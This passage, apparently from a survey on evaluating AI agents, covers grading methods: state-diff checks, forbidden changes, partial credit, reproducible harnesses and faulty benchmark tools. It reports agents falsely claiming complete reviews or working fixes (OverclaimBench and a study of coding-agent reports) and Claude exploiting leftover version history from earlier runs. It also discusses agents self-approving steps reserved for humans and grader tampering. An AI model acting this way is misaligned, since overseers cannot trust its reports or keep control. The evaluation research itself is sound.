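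Some actions marked wrong were as good as the stored answer. Li and colleagues replayed the choices in three simulated environments to see how many extra steps each one added. Among the errors GPT-6.1 made after reading correctly, this was true of 34%, 64% and 96%, depending on the environment.

The questions may also have missed a fact that mattered. Suppose an evaluator asks the hotel's support agent only whether the guest has a booking and whether policy allows quiet-room requests. The answer to both is yes whether or not the request is already on the booking, but the agent should edit the record in one case and leave it alone in the other. Li and colleagues give a test for this. Let G(*s*) be the set of correct actions in a snapshot *s*, and let S be a group of snapshots that share the same correct answers to the factual questions. The questions are sufficient for that group only if

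⋂ G(*s*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *s* in S

There has to be at least one action that is correct in every snapshot that fits the answers. Otherwise, a wrong action after correct answers can't be attributed to the decision alone.

The researchers then generated 1,200 snapshots that pass this test. Each one has four rules in order of priority, a default action and a history that establishes eight facts, four of them relevant. JEV answered questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly, and it chose the right action every time when it saw only a list of the facts. When it worked from the history, it was right 79.1% of the time. Adding the relevant facts to the history raised this to 97.4%, while adding irrelevant ones lowered it to 75.1%. A short program that applied the rules to JEV's own factual answers was right 99.6% of the time. JEV could identify the relevant facts but did not always combine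 them correctly to choose an action, which is a reasoning failure.

Most of GPT-6.1's mistakes, by contrast, were misreadings. It answered correctly from the history 92.8% of the time, and it had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors. The finding that models read correctly but act wrongly therefore applies mainly to models that answer without reasoning first, at least on tasks with explicit rules.

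On the original snapshots, supplying the correct factual answers helped much less, adding 3 to 7 points for most fast systems and 1.3 for GPT-6.1. On household tasks, telling JEV its next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, added 16.3 points, about three times as much as giving it a list of relevant facts. In all of these static items, the model receives the history and never has to search. The items can separate reading from deciding, but they don't test whether an agent would have found the facts.

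### Comparing an agent with a policy that sees the same data

In a long task, a poor result might mean that the agent missed something, or that nobody could have done much better with the information available. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is a test designed to distinguish these cases. An agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden conditions, such as port congestion and supplier health, affect its costs, and it sees only noisy signs of them. Every week it places an order and writes down its reasons.

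The researchers compare each agent's total cost with the costs of two programs. One orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores the warning signs. The other, the reference policy, sees exactly the same weekly data as the agent, updates its probabilities for each hidden condition and simulates about 200 possible futures before it orders. The score is:

skill = (cost of the simple program − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple program − cost of the reference policy)

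In one episode, the simple program spent $9,101, the reference policy $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The agent's skill score was (9,101 − 8,539) / (9,101 − 6,932) = 0.26, so it achieved about a quarter of the savings the warning signs made possible. If the reference policy had direct access to the hidden conditions, a low score might only mean that the agent lacked that information.

A language model read each week's reasons and recorded which problems the agent had named.

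| Model | Disruptions it named | Average skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

The four models detected nearly the same share of disruptions, usually within a week, but two of them did worse than a program that ignored the signs. Models ordered too little in some cases and too much in others. In the episode above, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a congested port. Weeks later, after two weeks out of stock, it ordered nothing because it counted 104 units as on their way, including units stuck behind that same congestion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units, although 117 were already in transit and demand was about 20 a week.

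Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mostly in how they act on their beliefs. But an agent can name a problem without having an accurate belief about it. An agent that writes "port congestion" gets credit even if it badly misjudges how long the congestion will last, and the detection rate doesn't penalize false alarms. The reference policy also knows the simulation's true probabilities, while the agent gets only a verbal description, so some of the shortfall in skill may come from poor estimates. Each model ran each episode once, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

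### Withholding something the agent needs

An agent in a workspace also has to notice when information is missing. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 tasks, half of them repository fixes and half database queries, and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each. In one database task, for example, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being told how fast counts as quick. The agent can use a tool to question a simulated colleague, which provides the missing information if the question is about one of the gaps.

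The researchers ran each task with all the information supplied, and again with some of it missing and a tool for asking questions. They counted a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Queries, full information | Queries, has to ask | Repository fixes, full information | Repository fixes, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
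| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

This comparison is cleaner than the one in SafeActBench because the agent works in the same workspace and has to produce the same result both times. The difference in scores comes from spotting the gaps, asking about them and using the answers. But the comparison overstates how much worse agents would do on ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. An agent also has to fill every gap to pass. If it catches each one 60% of the time, independently of the others, it will catch all four of a task's gaps in only 13% of attempts.

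Many of the gaps aren't visible in the instruction. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and about 11% when it had only the task description. A static item that showed a model the instruction and asked what was missing would miss most of the skill these tasks need. An agent can also explore thoroughly and still not ask. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify failed runs, and in 45% of one class of Claude's failures, the agent wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

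### Comparing a plan with the run that follows

A static test that grades an agent's plan would take fewer resources. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) shows how well this would predict what the agent does. Its 52 tasks come from the records of real laboratories. The agent designs experiments, a second agent returns results based on those records, and a third grades the final report against what the laboratory eventually found. The grader is a language model that follows a list of criteria, not a set of scripted checks.

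Before each run, Claude Opus 5.5 read the files and wrote a plan. Wan and Zhu grouped each task's key decisions by how well the plan covered them, then looked at the run's score on each group.

| How the plan covered the decision | Share of available points earned in the run |
|---|---|
| Stated it in full | 87% |
| Stated only the principle | 66% |
| Didn't mention it | 62% |

The plan was informative, but giving no credit for decisions it didn't mention would have been far too harsh. The agent earned 62% of the points on those decisions, presumably because it could work out what to do from results that came in during the run. The researchers also asked the model about the decisions without giving it any files, and sorting the decisions by those answers put the groups in the same order. A static question can therefore indicate which decisions an agent is more likely to get right, though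 some decisions may be easier than others in any format, which would produce the same pattern. The comparison didn't test whether static questions would rank models in the same order as the full tasks.

A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. Eleven decisions lost points in the run even though the plan had stated them in full. The agent carried out nine of these as planned, but then misread its results or reported them wrongly.

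One failed run shows how hard it can be to tell a reasoning failure from a grounding failure. A test for sugar in oysters was reading about 30% too low. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, ruled them out and looked elsewhere. The fault was in a one-microliter transfer that the agent never tested, which delivered only about 70% of the sample. The agent lacked a fact about the workspace, so this was a grounding failure, but it came from a reasoning error, because the agent had drawn too broad a conclusion from the water check.

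### An audit of 150 failed runs

All of these experiments set up the failure in advance. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead investigated why ordinary benchmark runs had failed. They sampled 150 public trajectories that executable graders or answer matching had marked as fails. Of these, 57 came from the Verified version of OSWorld and 23 or 24 from each of four web benchmarks (WebArena, VisualWebArena, WorkArena and AssistantBench). They spread the sample across agents and, for OSWorld, across types of application.

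Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently read and labeled every trajectory, including the screenshots. They first decided whether the agent had really failed and, if it had, looked for the earliest mistake that caused the failure. Two groups of people did the same for 104 runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. The final labels came from human judgment for those 104 runs and from the models' shared answer for the other 46.

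The audit found that 23 of the 150 failing grades were wrong, or 15.3% (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen were false negatives. In one WebArena task, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the answer matching rejected the list. The other seven were broken tasks that no agent could have completed as released. One required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery, and in several web tasks the agent ran into a CAPTCHA or a dead search engine. Five more runs had too little evidence to judge.

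WebArena had five false negatives in 23 runs, and AssistantBench had five broken tasks in 23. WorkArena, whose checks read fields in business records, had no wrong verdicts in 24. These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, but they show that how reliable a failing verdict is depends on the checks used. Coding tests have the same problem, which a later section covers.

The other 122 runs were genuine failures, with these causes:

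| Cause | Runs | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and checking | 48 | 39.3% | Repeating an action that has no effect (36 runs) |
| Planning | 43 | 35.2% | Going in circles without a new approach (20 runs) |
| Execution and grounding | 17 | 13.9% | Choosing the wrong control or spot on the screen (9 runs) |
| Something else | 6 | 4.9% | |
| Unclear | 8 | 6.6% | |

Dong and colleagues use "grounding" in the narrow sense common in work on desktop agents, which leaves out noticing the effect of an action. This makes grounding seem like a small problem in the table. In one WorkArena run, for example, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Counting the 36 runs with this kind of repetition and the four with missed or faulty checks, along with the nine wrong clicks, gives 49 of 122, or 40%. That figure is rough, because clicking 27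 times despite seeing "No Results" could also be a failure of reasoning.

The labels are uncertain. The two language models agreed fairly well on whether a fail was genuine (κ = 0.71, where κ discounts the agreement expected by chance), but less well on its cause (κ = 0.41). A difference of a few points between two causes therefore doesn't mean much, though feedback and planning problems each outnumber execution problems by more than two to one.

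The two models found fewer of the grading errors when the trajectories had no screenshots. One found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. The audit covered only fails, so it doesn't show how many passes were wrong.

### What one can conclude from a pass, a fail or a static score

If the hotel's support agent passes and the checks are sound, the evaluator can say that the agent, in this harness, left the booking and the ticket as the task required. A pass doesn't show whether the agent understood the situation. In Li and colleagues' coding snapshots, JEV chose the correct next action all 300 times but answered only 85.2% of the factual questions correctly. An evaluator who wants to claim that the agent read the hotel's policy before editing the booking needs a check on the trajectory, such as an evidence ledger.

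After a fail, the evaluator should check whether the verdict is right before looking for a cause. A confirmed fail shows only that the agent didn't complete the task under those conditions, not that it can't reason about hotel policy or that it would fail again. Reading the trajectory may suggest a cause, which the evaluator can test by giving the agent more help and running each version of the task several times. For example, the evaluator could put the policy and the booking in the prompt and leave everything else the same. If the agent now passes reliably, it probably had trouble finding those records. If it still fails, the evaluator could also tell it exactly which edit to make. An agent that fails even then has a problem with carrying out the action or checking the result.

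A high static score supports the claim that the model can draw the right conclusion from evidence someone else selected, if the score is well above chance. It doesn't show whether the model would have found that evidence itself. Wan and Zhu reran 33 of their laboratory tasks with the files supplied but no experiments allowed, and neither of the two models they tried passed any.

A low static score is more useful for predicting failure, but it doesn't prove that the agent will fail in the workspace. If a model is given the hotel's policy and still answers incorrectly about what the hotel may promise a guest, looking the policy up won't help. But if the question leaves out information that the agent could look up in the workspace, the agent may do better on the real task than on the static test.

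## Writing checks on the state an agent leaves

A check covers only the part of the workspace that its author thought to inspect. The line of Python that detects the failure of Microsoft's hotel agent reads one field of one booking, so it would pass an agent that wrote the guest's request into that field and then cancelled another guest's stay. The author of a check therefore has to decide what the agent should change, what it should leave alone, and whether the steps it takes matter.

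### Code: tests from a human fix

SWE-bench checks an agent's work with tests that programmers submitted when they fixed the same bug. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed code changes, from the benchmark's 12 projects. They kept the ones that a project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's test files. For each one, they ran the new tests on the old code, then added the rest of the change and ran them again. A test that fails the first time and passes the second is a *fail-to-pass* test. They dropped every candidate that had no such test or didn't install and run properly, which left about one pull request in 40.

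The grader also runs *pass-to-pass* tests, which pass both before and after the human fix. These regression tests fail if a change breaks something that used to work. The median number per task is 51. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), the official evaluation service applies the agent's edit and the programmer's test files to a copy of the old repository, then runs both groups of tests. The run fails if any test fails.

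Grading needs both groups of tests. An agent that changed nothing would pass all the regression tests, and an agent that fixed the bug by breaking another feature could pass the fail-to-pass tests. Because the fail-to-pass tests fail on the untouched code, an agent that does nothing always scores zero, whereas on τ-bench's airline tasks it can score above zero.

The design misses anything that the project's own tests don't exercise. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so the evidence that the bug is gone often comes from a single test that a programmer wrote with a particular fix in mind. Such a test can also be stricter than the bug report, which a later section covers.

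A test can also go from failing to passing without having detected the bug. *SWE-Factory* (2025), a system that builds tasks of this kind automatically, found tests that failed before the fix only because they couldn't run, for instance because they called a function that didn't exist yet. An agent could fix the bug and still fail these "error2pass" tests because it gave the new function a different name. *SWE-Factory* advises against using them because they can make models look worse than they are.

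The basic design has lasted. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists successors for other programming languages, issues that include images, and whole new features. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks but, according to OpenAI, still requires an agent to pass new tests without breaking existing functionality. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

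### Code: comparison with a working program

When an agent writes a whole program from scratch, there is no human fix to take tests from, so *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing program as the standard. The agent gets a working program, such as the database SQLite or the video tool FFmpeg, with its documentation but without its source code, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. It can run the original as often as it likes, but it can't read the original's file or use the internet.

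Another agent wrote the hidden tests by running the original program on many inputs and recording the results. Each test runs the rebuilt program on one of those inputs and compares its results, such as printed text, created files or the exit code (a number that signals success or failure), with the original's. The 200 tasks have 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. Because the tests don't check source code, the rebuilt program can use any algorithm or programming language. Models used a different language from the original's in half of the runs.

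Many of the machine-written tests were too easy at first. Some checked only that the program exited normally or that its output contained a very short piece of text. Yang and colleagues measured the problem by running the tests on a dummy program that was obviously wrong. Without screening, the dummy passed an average of 18.5% of the tests. A script that flagged weak tests for the agent to rewrite cut this to 3.7%, and the researchers then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed.

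They also measured *line coverage*, the share of the original's source lines that run during the tests. On a sample of 100 projects, the machine-written tests averaged 79.7% and the projects' own tests averaged 56.8%, though many of the projects' tests checked small internal parts. On 12 projects that already had tests of the whole program's behavior, the machine-written tests covered slightly less than the human-written ones, 62.2% compared with 66.1%.

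High coverage doesn't guarantee good tests, because a line can run and produce a wrong result that no test checks. The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a rebuilt program could pass while running many times slower than the original. Their fairness is also disputed. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, use two commands that the documentation doesn't mention. Yang and colleagues had audited all 200 tasks and found no such tests.

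### Files and applications: fetch and compare

Most desktop tasks don't come with existing tests, so Xie and colleagues had to write OSWorld's evaluation scripts themselves. Each script fetches a piece of state from the virtual machine, such as a saved spreadsheet, a settings file or the browser's cookies. It then compares that state with a stored value, a reference file or a rule. For the task about Amazon's cookies, the rule is that no stored cookie may belong to Amazon.

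The choice of what to fetch matters as much as the comparison. A script that reads a saved spreadsheet will fail an agent that made the right edit but never saved it, which is fair only if the task called for a saved file. A script that checks only that Amazon's cookies are gone would pass an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser, logging the user out of other sites. Requiring a whole file to match a reference would catch unintended changes of this kind, but it could also fail a spreadsheet because of a different column width. A safer script checks the cells that the task should change and confirms that the values in the other cells are unchanged.

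The first OSWorld graded each task as pass or fail. *OSWorld 2.0* argues that this is too coarse for its much longer tasks, because an agent that does most of the work but misses a final step scores zero, the same as one that makes no progress. It therefore splits each task into an average of 27.25 checkpoints and gives points for each. The grader checks them all against the final state rather than during the run, so an agent can do the work in any order.

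Scripts can't grade some checkpoints, such as whether an edited image looks right or an email suits its context. For these, a language model answers yes-or-no questions from a checklist. The researchers accepted a model judge's instructions only if the judge consistently answered correctly on labeled examples, including wrong results that could easily pass for right ones. Model judgments account for 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score on any one task.

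That share is small, but it can make scores from different papers hard to compare. In its OSWorld 2.0 tests, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) used Qwen3.7-Plus as the agent, the simulated user and the judge, so the model graded part of its own work.

### Databases: expected and forbidden changes

Databases are easier to check thoroughly. A script can copy all the records before the run, copy them again afterwards and list every difference. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) uses this method to grade agents that handle construction companies' finances. For each task, the grader has a list of changes that must appear and a list of changes that must not. Srivastava took the idea from AppWorld, a benchmark set in simulated consumer apps, where it stops an agent from passing by changing everything it can.

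In the earlier request to refund a duplicate charge, C1 and C2 are both for $49.99. An agent might correctly refund C2 but then mistakenly refund C1 as well.

| Difference between the two copies | Grader with the expected change only | Grader with expected and forbidden changes |
|---|---|---|
| C2 goes from "paid" to "refunded" | Required, and present | Required, and present |
| C1 goes from "paid" to "refunded" | Not inspected | Forbidden, and present |
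| **Verdict** | **Pass (a false positive)** | **Fail** |

Let D be the set of differences, E the expected changes and F the forbidden ones. The second grader returns a pass if

E ⊆ D and D ∩ F = ∅

so every expected change has to be there and no forbidden one may be.

This rule's weakness is that somebody has to think of everything in F. If the agent had left C1 alone but added a $49.99 store credit, a list containing only C1 would not have covered the credit. The strictest alternative is D = E, which allows no change that the author didn't expect. τ-bench comes close by comparing the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also searches the agent's replies for required facts. But such a strict comparison can fail good work because of a timestamp or a differently worded note.

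A compromise is to write down the harmless changes as well. If A is the set of those, the rule becomes

E ⊆ D ⊆ E ∪ A

If the author forgets something, the test will now give a false negative instead of a false positive. That is usually the better mistake while building a test, because people tend to investigate a surprising failure but not a pass.

Double transactions happen in real test runs too. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes one from its set of 555 tasks in areas such as retail, travel and customer support, in which an agent put a $15.50 checkout through twice. The checks on the agent's reply to the customer, the tools it called and the order of the calls all passed. Only the check on the final state failed, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

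Some requirements span several systems, such as when an event in one system requires a matching record in another. In many simulations, the software would create that record automatically, so a check for it would pass whatever the agent did. *AGENTMERCURY* (Jeong and Yoon, 2026) generates simulated companies whose software deliberately doesn't enforce such rules. The agent has to create the record itself, and may first have to find the rule in the company's documents. After the run, a database query checks whether the record exists.

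Comparing two copies of a database can't reveal actions that left no trace in the data, such as looking at another customer's account or changing a balance and then changing it back. Detecting these actions requires checking the agent's trajectory.

### Order, prohibited actions and required reading

In 164 of the CRM-Agent-Bench tasks, the grader checks the order of certain tool calls. It usually checks for a *subsequence*, meaning the named calls must appear in the given order but other calls may come between them. For example, if the agent must verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund, it can look up the purchase, verify the identity, read the returns policy and then issue the refund, but it fails if it issues the refund before verifying the identity. A stricter version requires the exact sequence of the named calls, so repeating one of them also fails.

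Another 107 tasks, some overlapping with these, prohibit certain calls, and the grader counts an attempt as a violation even if the tool rejected it. An agent whose forbidden transfer is blocked leaves the same final state as one that never tried, but most companies would want to know the difference. In 31 tasks the grader also fails any call that contains somebody else's identifiers, which catches an agent that reads another customer's records without changing them.

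In CFAgentBench, 278 of the 1,014 task descriptions include a step, such as a payment, a payroll run or a tax filing, that the agent must prepare and leave for a person to approve. An agent that carries out the step itself fails, even if the payment is correct. The simulated payment tools record the call and reply that it is pending human approval, but never move money. An agent that intended to pay outright could therefore make the same call and leave the same record as one that intended to ask for approval, so a pass is only weak evidence that the agent would wait for approval when using a tool that really pays.

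Required reading is harder to check, because an agent can learn the same fact in several ways. SafeActBench's evidence ledger handles this for individual facts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method for files in their test, OverclaimBench. They count a file as "touched" if any tool's output includes at least one line that occurs in no other file in the collection. This applies whether the agent opened the file, searched it or started a helper agent (a subagent) to read it.

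This measure is lenient because a file counts as touched once the agent has read one line of it. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines. A stricter version predicts results well. The researchers planted defects in the files and listed the lines an agent would need to see to find each one. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all of those lines had appeared in their tool output, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't.

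Trajectory checks are flawed when they enforce the route their author would take, such as the fixed order of tool calls in Microsoft's example, instead of the requirement behind it. Suppose the hotel's policy requires the agent to confirm whose booking it is before editing it. A check that demands a call to one particular lookup tool would fail an agent that got the guest's name from a search instead. Checking what information reached the agent, as OverclaimBench does, avoids this error. A grader should also enforce an order only where the policy requires one.

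CRM-Agent-Bench requires particular tool calls in 529 of its 555 tasks but inspects the final state in only 200, so it may fail agents that reach an acceptable result by another route. Wrong or missing calls are the largest category of failure for all 16 systems, at 54 to 157 tasks each, partly because a run that fails several checks goes into that category first. Without a check on the final state, there is no way to tell whether any of these runs reached an acceptable result.

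When a task can be completed in too many ways to script checks for them all, a language model can grade the trajectory instead. Dong and colleagues give the example of WeaveBench, whose model judge gets the files, screenshots and logs along with the list of actions.

### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

OverclaimBench tests how far a grader can trust an agent's closing message, which would save a lot of work if it were reliable. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to explain what their review had covered. All the files in a job fit into each model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, but the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs.

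| What happened | Runs | Planted defects the agents missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| It left files out and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| It left files out and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| It left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Even if all 366 agents in the first row had claimed a complete review, more than half of all such claims would have been false. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew the review was unfinished.

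These rates don't apply to ordinary work. The researchers made the jobs long and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, and they tuned the jobs mainly on Claude Opus. A script identified which files the agents had touched, but a language model sorted the reports into the categories above.

False reports are common in everyday use as well. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. In one session, a user's server couldn't find its database tables, and the agent said its change would ensure the tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent had edited the code, but the routine it relied on discarded every instruction for creating a table.

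Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of completion, though the numbers are small. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared agents' final reports with their trajectories and delivered files. These records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion.

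A grader should also check the closing message when it is part of the job. The hotel's agent has to tell the guest that a quiet room isn't guaranteed, and a grader can look for that in the reply. It should check the booking separately, and it can record a false statement about the booking as its own failure.

### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

ThinkingBox multiplies its checks together, so one failed check makes the whole score zero. The alternative is to give each check cᵢ a weight wᵢ and add up the points:

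score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ, where the weights add up to 1

One CFAgentBench task concerns a $101,700 change to the scope of a building job. The agent has to decide whether the change raises the price of the contract or only moves money within the budget. It then enters the change in the accounts and leaves it pending for a manager to approve. The right classification is worth 0.5, the right effect on contract and budget 0.3, and leaving the entry pending 0.2. Four possible runs would score as follows:

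| Run | Classification (0.5) | Effect (0.3) | Left pending (0.2) | Partial credit | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does everything right | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Enters it correctly, then approves it itself | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Classifies it wrongly but leaves it pending | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All-or-nothing scoring gives the last three runs the same score, although the second agent clearly understood more than the others. Partial credit separates them, but it gives 0.8 to an agent that approved its own accounting entry, which the task forbids. In a finance department, that could be worse than doing nothing. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring a run zero if any forbidden change occurred and giving partial credit otherwise.

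Partial credit also inflates scores when some checks pass before the agent has done anything. With partial credit, an agent that never touched the code would get 51 of 52 points, or 98%, on a SWE-bench task with one fail-to-pass test and 51 regression tests. SWE-bench avoids this by requiring every test to pass. ProgramBench can report the share of tests passed because it removes the tests that a dummy program passes.

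All-or-nothing scores are easier to interpret, but they are uninformative when no model passes. In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested on ProgramBench passed every test on any task, so only less strict measures showed that some models were much better than others. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. The researchers use the share of tests passed only to compare models, because a single failed test can indicate a fundamental flaw in a program.

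OSWorld 2.0 publishes both a binary accuracy and a partial score. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the first is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the second is the average share of checkpoints satisfied. The best system in *OSWorld 2.0* completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It therefore earned an average of about 43% of the points on the tasks it didn't complete ((54.8 − 20.6) / 79.4).

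The two scores together imply that the agent's failures cluster in certain tasks or follow from one another. If each of a task's 27 or so checkpoints had an independent 54.8% chance of passing, the agent would almost never complete a task, but it completed a fifth of them. Forgetting one constraint can make many checkpoints fail, so this pattern fits the explanation in *OSWorld 2.0*, which attributes the failures less to clumsy clicking than to losing track of constraints, missing information that arrives halfway through, and skipping the final verification.

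### Pass rates for each kind of check

An evaluator can keep a strict verdict and still show where agents fall short by publishing the pass rate of each kind of check. CRM-Agent-Bench does this. A run succeeds only if it passes every check that its task declares, and the 16 systems succeeded on 64.3% to 83.6% of the tasks. Their pass rates on the separate checks were:

| Kind of check | Tasks that use it | Pass rate across the 16 systems |
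|---|---|---|
| Required tool calls | 529 | 70.3–89.8% |
| Arguments of those calls | 493 | 70.2–90.7% |
| Content of the replies | 402 | above 77% for all, 92.3% for the top-ranked system |
| Expected final state | 180 | 73.9–96.7% |
| Forbidden calls, arguments and changes | 165 | 84.8–95.2% |

The rows in the table cover different tasks, so agents may score higher on reaching the right state than on making the right calls only because the tasks with a state check are easier. For a fair comparison, Banerjee and colleagues graded four systems on all 555 tasks, adding the checks one at a time. Grading the replies alone would have overstated the systems' success rates by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. The model that judges the replies is given only the conversation, so it can't verify that a refund the agent mentions went through.

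Reporting separate rates also helps distinguish cautious agents from competent ones. On the 165 tasks that prohibit something, the systems respected all the prohibitions in 91.2% of runs but met every requirement in only 66.8%. Nemotron Super 3 120B, an open-weight model, respected the prohibitions most often, at 95.2%, but ranked 14th of the 16 systems overall. It also made the fewest tool calls per task, and an agent that does less has fewer chances to break a rule.

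## Building a workspace that gives repeatable results

A check on the final state is useful only if that state reflects what the agent did. If the hotel booking still contains a quiet-room request from an earlier run, an agent that does nothing will pass. No agent can pass if the booking tool silently discards every edit. An evaluator therefore has to control the workspace as carefully as the checks.

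### The steps of a repeatable run

For the hotel task, the procedure looks like this:

1. Build the booking system from an image, a saved copy of an operating system and its software, with every version fixed.
2. Load the same starting records, including the booking with its empty `special_requests` list and the open ticket.
3. Run the agent with the same time limit, memory and processing power as every other agent.
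4. Stop the agent and copy the final records before anything else can change them.
5. Run the checks on that copy, in a process the agent could not have altered.
6. Delete the workspace and build a new one for the next run.

*STAGE-Claw* (2026), a system for generating and running agent tasks, follows much the same cycle. Each step prevents a different kind of error.

Fixed images don't control what a task downloads while it runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used fixed images but allowed internet access, and Terminal-Bench (2026) found that outside software or services had since changed for nine of the benchmark's 89 tasks.

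Cutting off the internet solves that problem but can make a grader reject fixes that need package versions it hasn't stored. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) graded fixes to Go programs offline, with a stored set of packages that covered what the reference solution needed. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks chosen for this test. But of 15 other fixes that the benchmark had accepted, six failed because they used different package versions, and all six passed once those versions were available. The study deliberately used tasks where this was likely, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a passing reference solution isn't enough evidence that an offline grader is fair.

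Leftovers from earlier runs can raise or lower scores. Anthropic found that Claude gained an advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history from previous attempts. Shared workspaces can also run out of memory or disk space, which makes many runs fail together. Ten runs that fail this way look like strong evidence against the agent, even though they all result from a single infrastructure failure.

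Failing to freeze the result can do even more damage. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) audited the grader of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The grader finds the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out the reference solution in it. It returns the right verdict but leaves the reference solution's records in the database. τ-bench's own program never reads the database again, so its scores aren't affected. But Chen's harness graded each run again after the conversation had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself.

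Across 4,320 runs by four agents, the recorded success rate was 94.3%. When Chen replayed the saved tool calls on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5%. The error had also distorted comparisons between agents, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had been about level with Qwen3.7-Plus at the top but was 8.8 percentage points behind after the correction. Chen could fix the scores without rerunning the agents only because the harness had saved every tool call.

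Grading in a separate process protects the checks from the agent. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agents in containers, can start a second container for the grader and copy over only the files listed in the task. The agent then can't break the tests by accident when it upgrades a software package, and deliberate tampering, which a later section covers, is harder. The task's author can also install the tests' packages in advance, so a failed download doesn't ruin the grading. But the grader has only the copied files, so it can't check, for example, whether a web server is still running.

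### Tools that don't do what they promise

Isolation doesn't help if the workspace's tools are faulty. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) audited 34 tools for changing records in four benchmarks, testing whether each tool's code matched its description.

One tool in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, adds mobile data to a phone line. According to its description, the line must be active. The researchers turned that requirement into a condition that a program could test. Their checker then built a fresh workspace and saved its state before and after calling the tool on a suspended line. The tool added 40 GB and billed the customer $80, because somebody had disabled the code that should have stopped it.

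The checker also makes calls that should succeed, and sets of calls that differ in only one input. It looks for six classes of defect:

| Defect class | What happens | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports success, but the promised change is missing | MedAgentBench's tool for updating patient records changes nothing |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts even though a stated condition is false | The data added to a suspended line |
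| Ignored argument | An input that should matter has no effect on the state | A car-rental tool repeats the end time in its reply but doesn't store it |
| Partial effect | Only some of the promised changes happen | A calendar tool marks an event as canceled, but the event still appears in listings |
| Invariant break | A series of permitted calls leaves the records breaking a general rule | None found |
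| Reset leak | A reset doesn't restore the starting state | None found |

The researchers confirmed seven tool defects and one flaw in a grader, then found more when they extended the audit. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for the security of tool-using agents, they eventually audited all 25 tools they had identified as changing records. At least 5 didn't match their descriptions.

The true number may be higher, because the checker caught only 11 of the 51 defects that the researchers planted in real tools. Most of the misses occurred because none of its test calls triggered the defect. People found seven of the eight original problems by reading the source code. A clean result from the checker is therefore weak evidence that a tool works, and an evaluator should also read the code.

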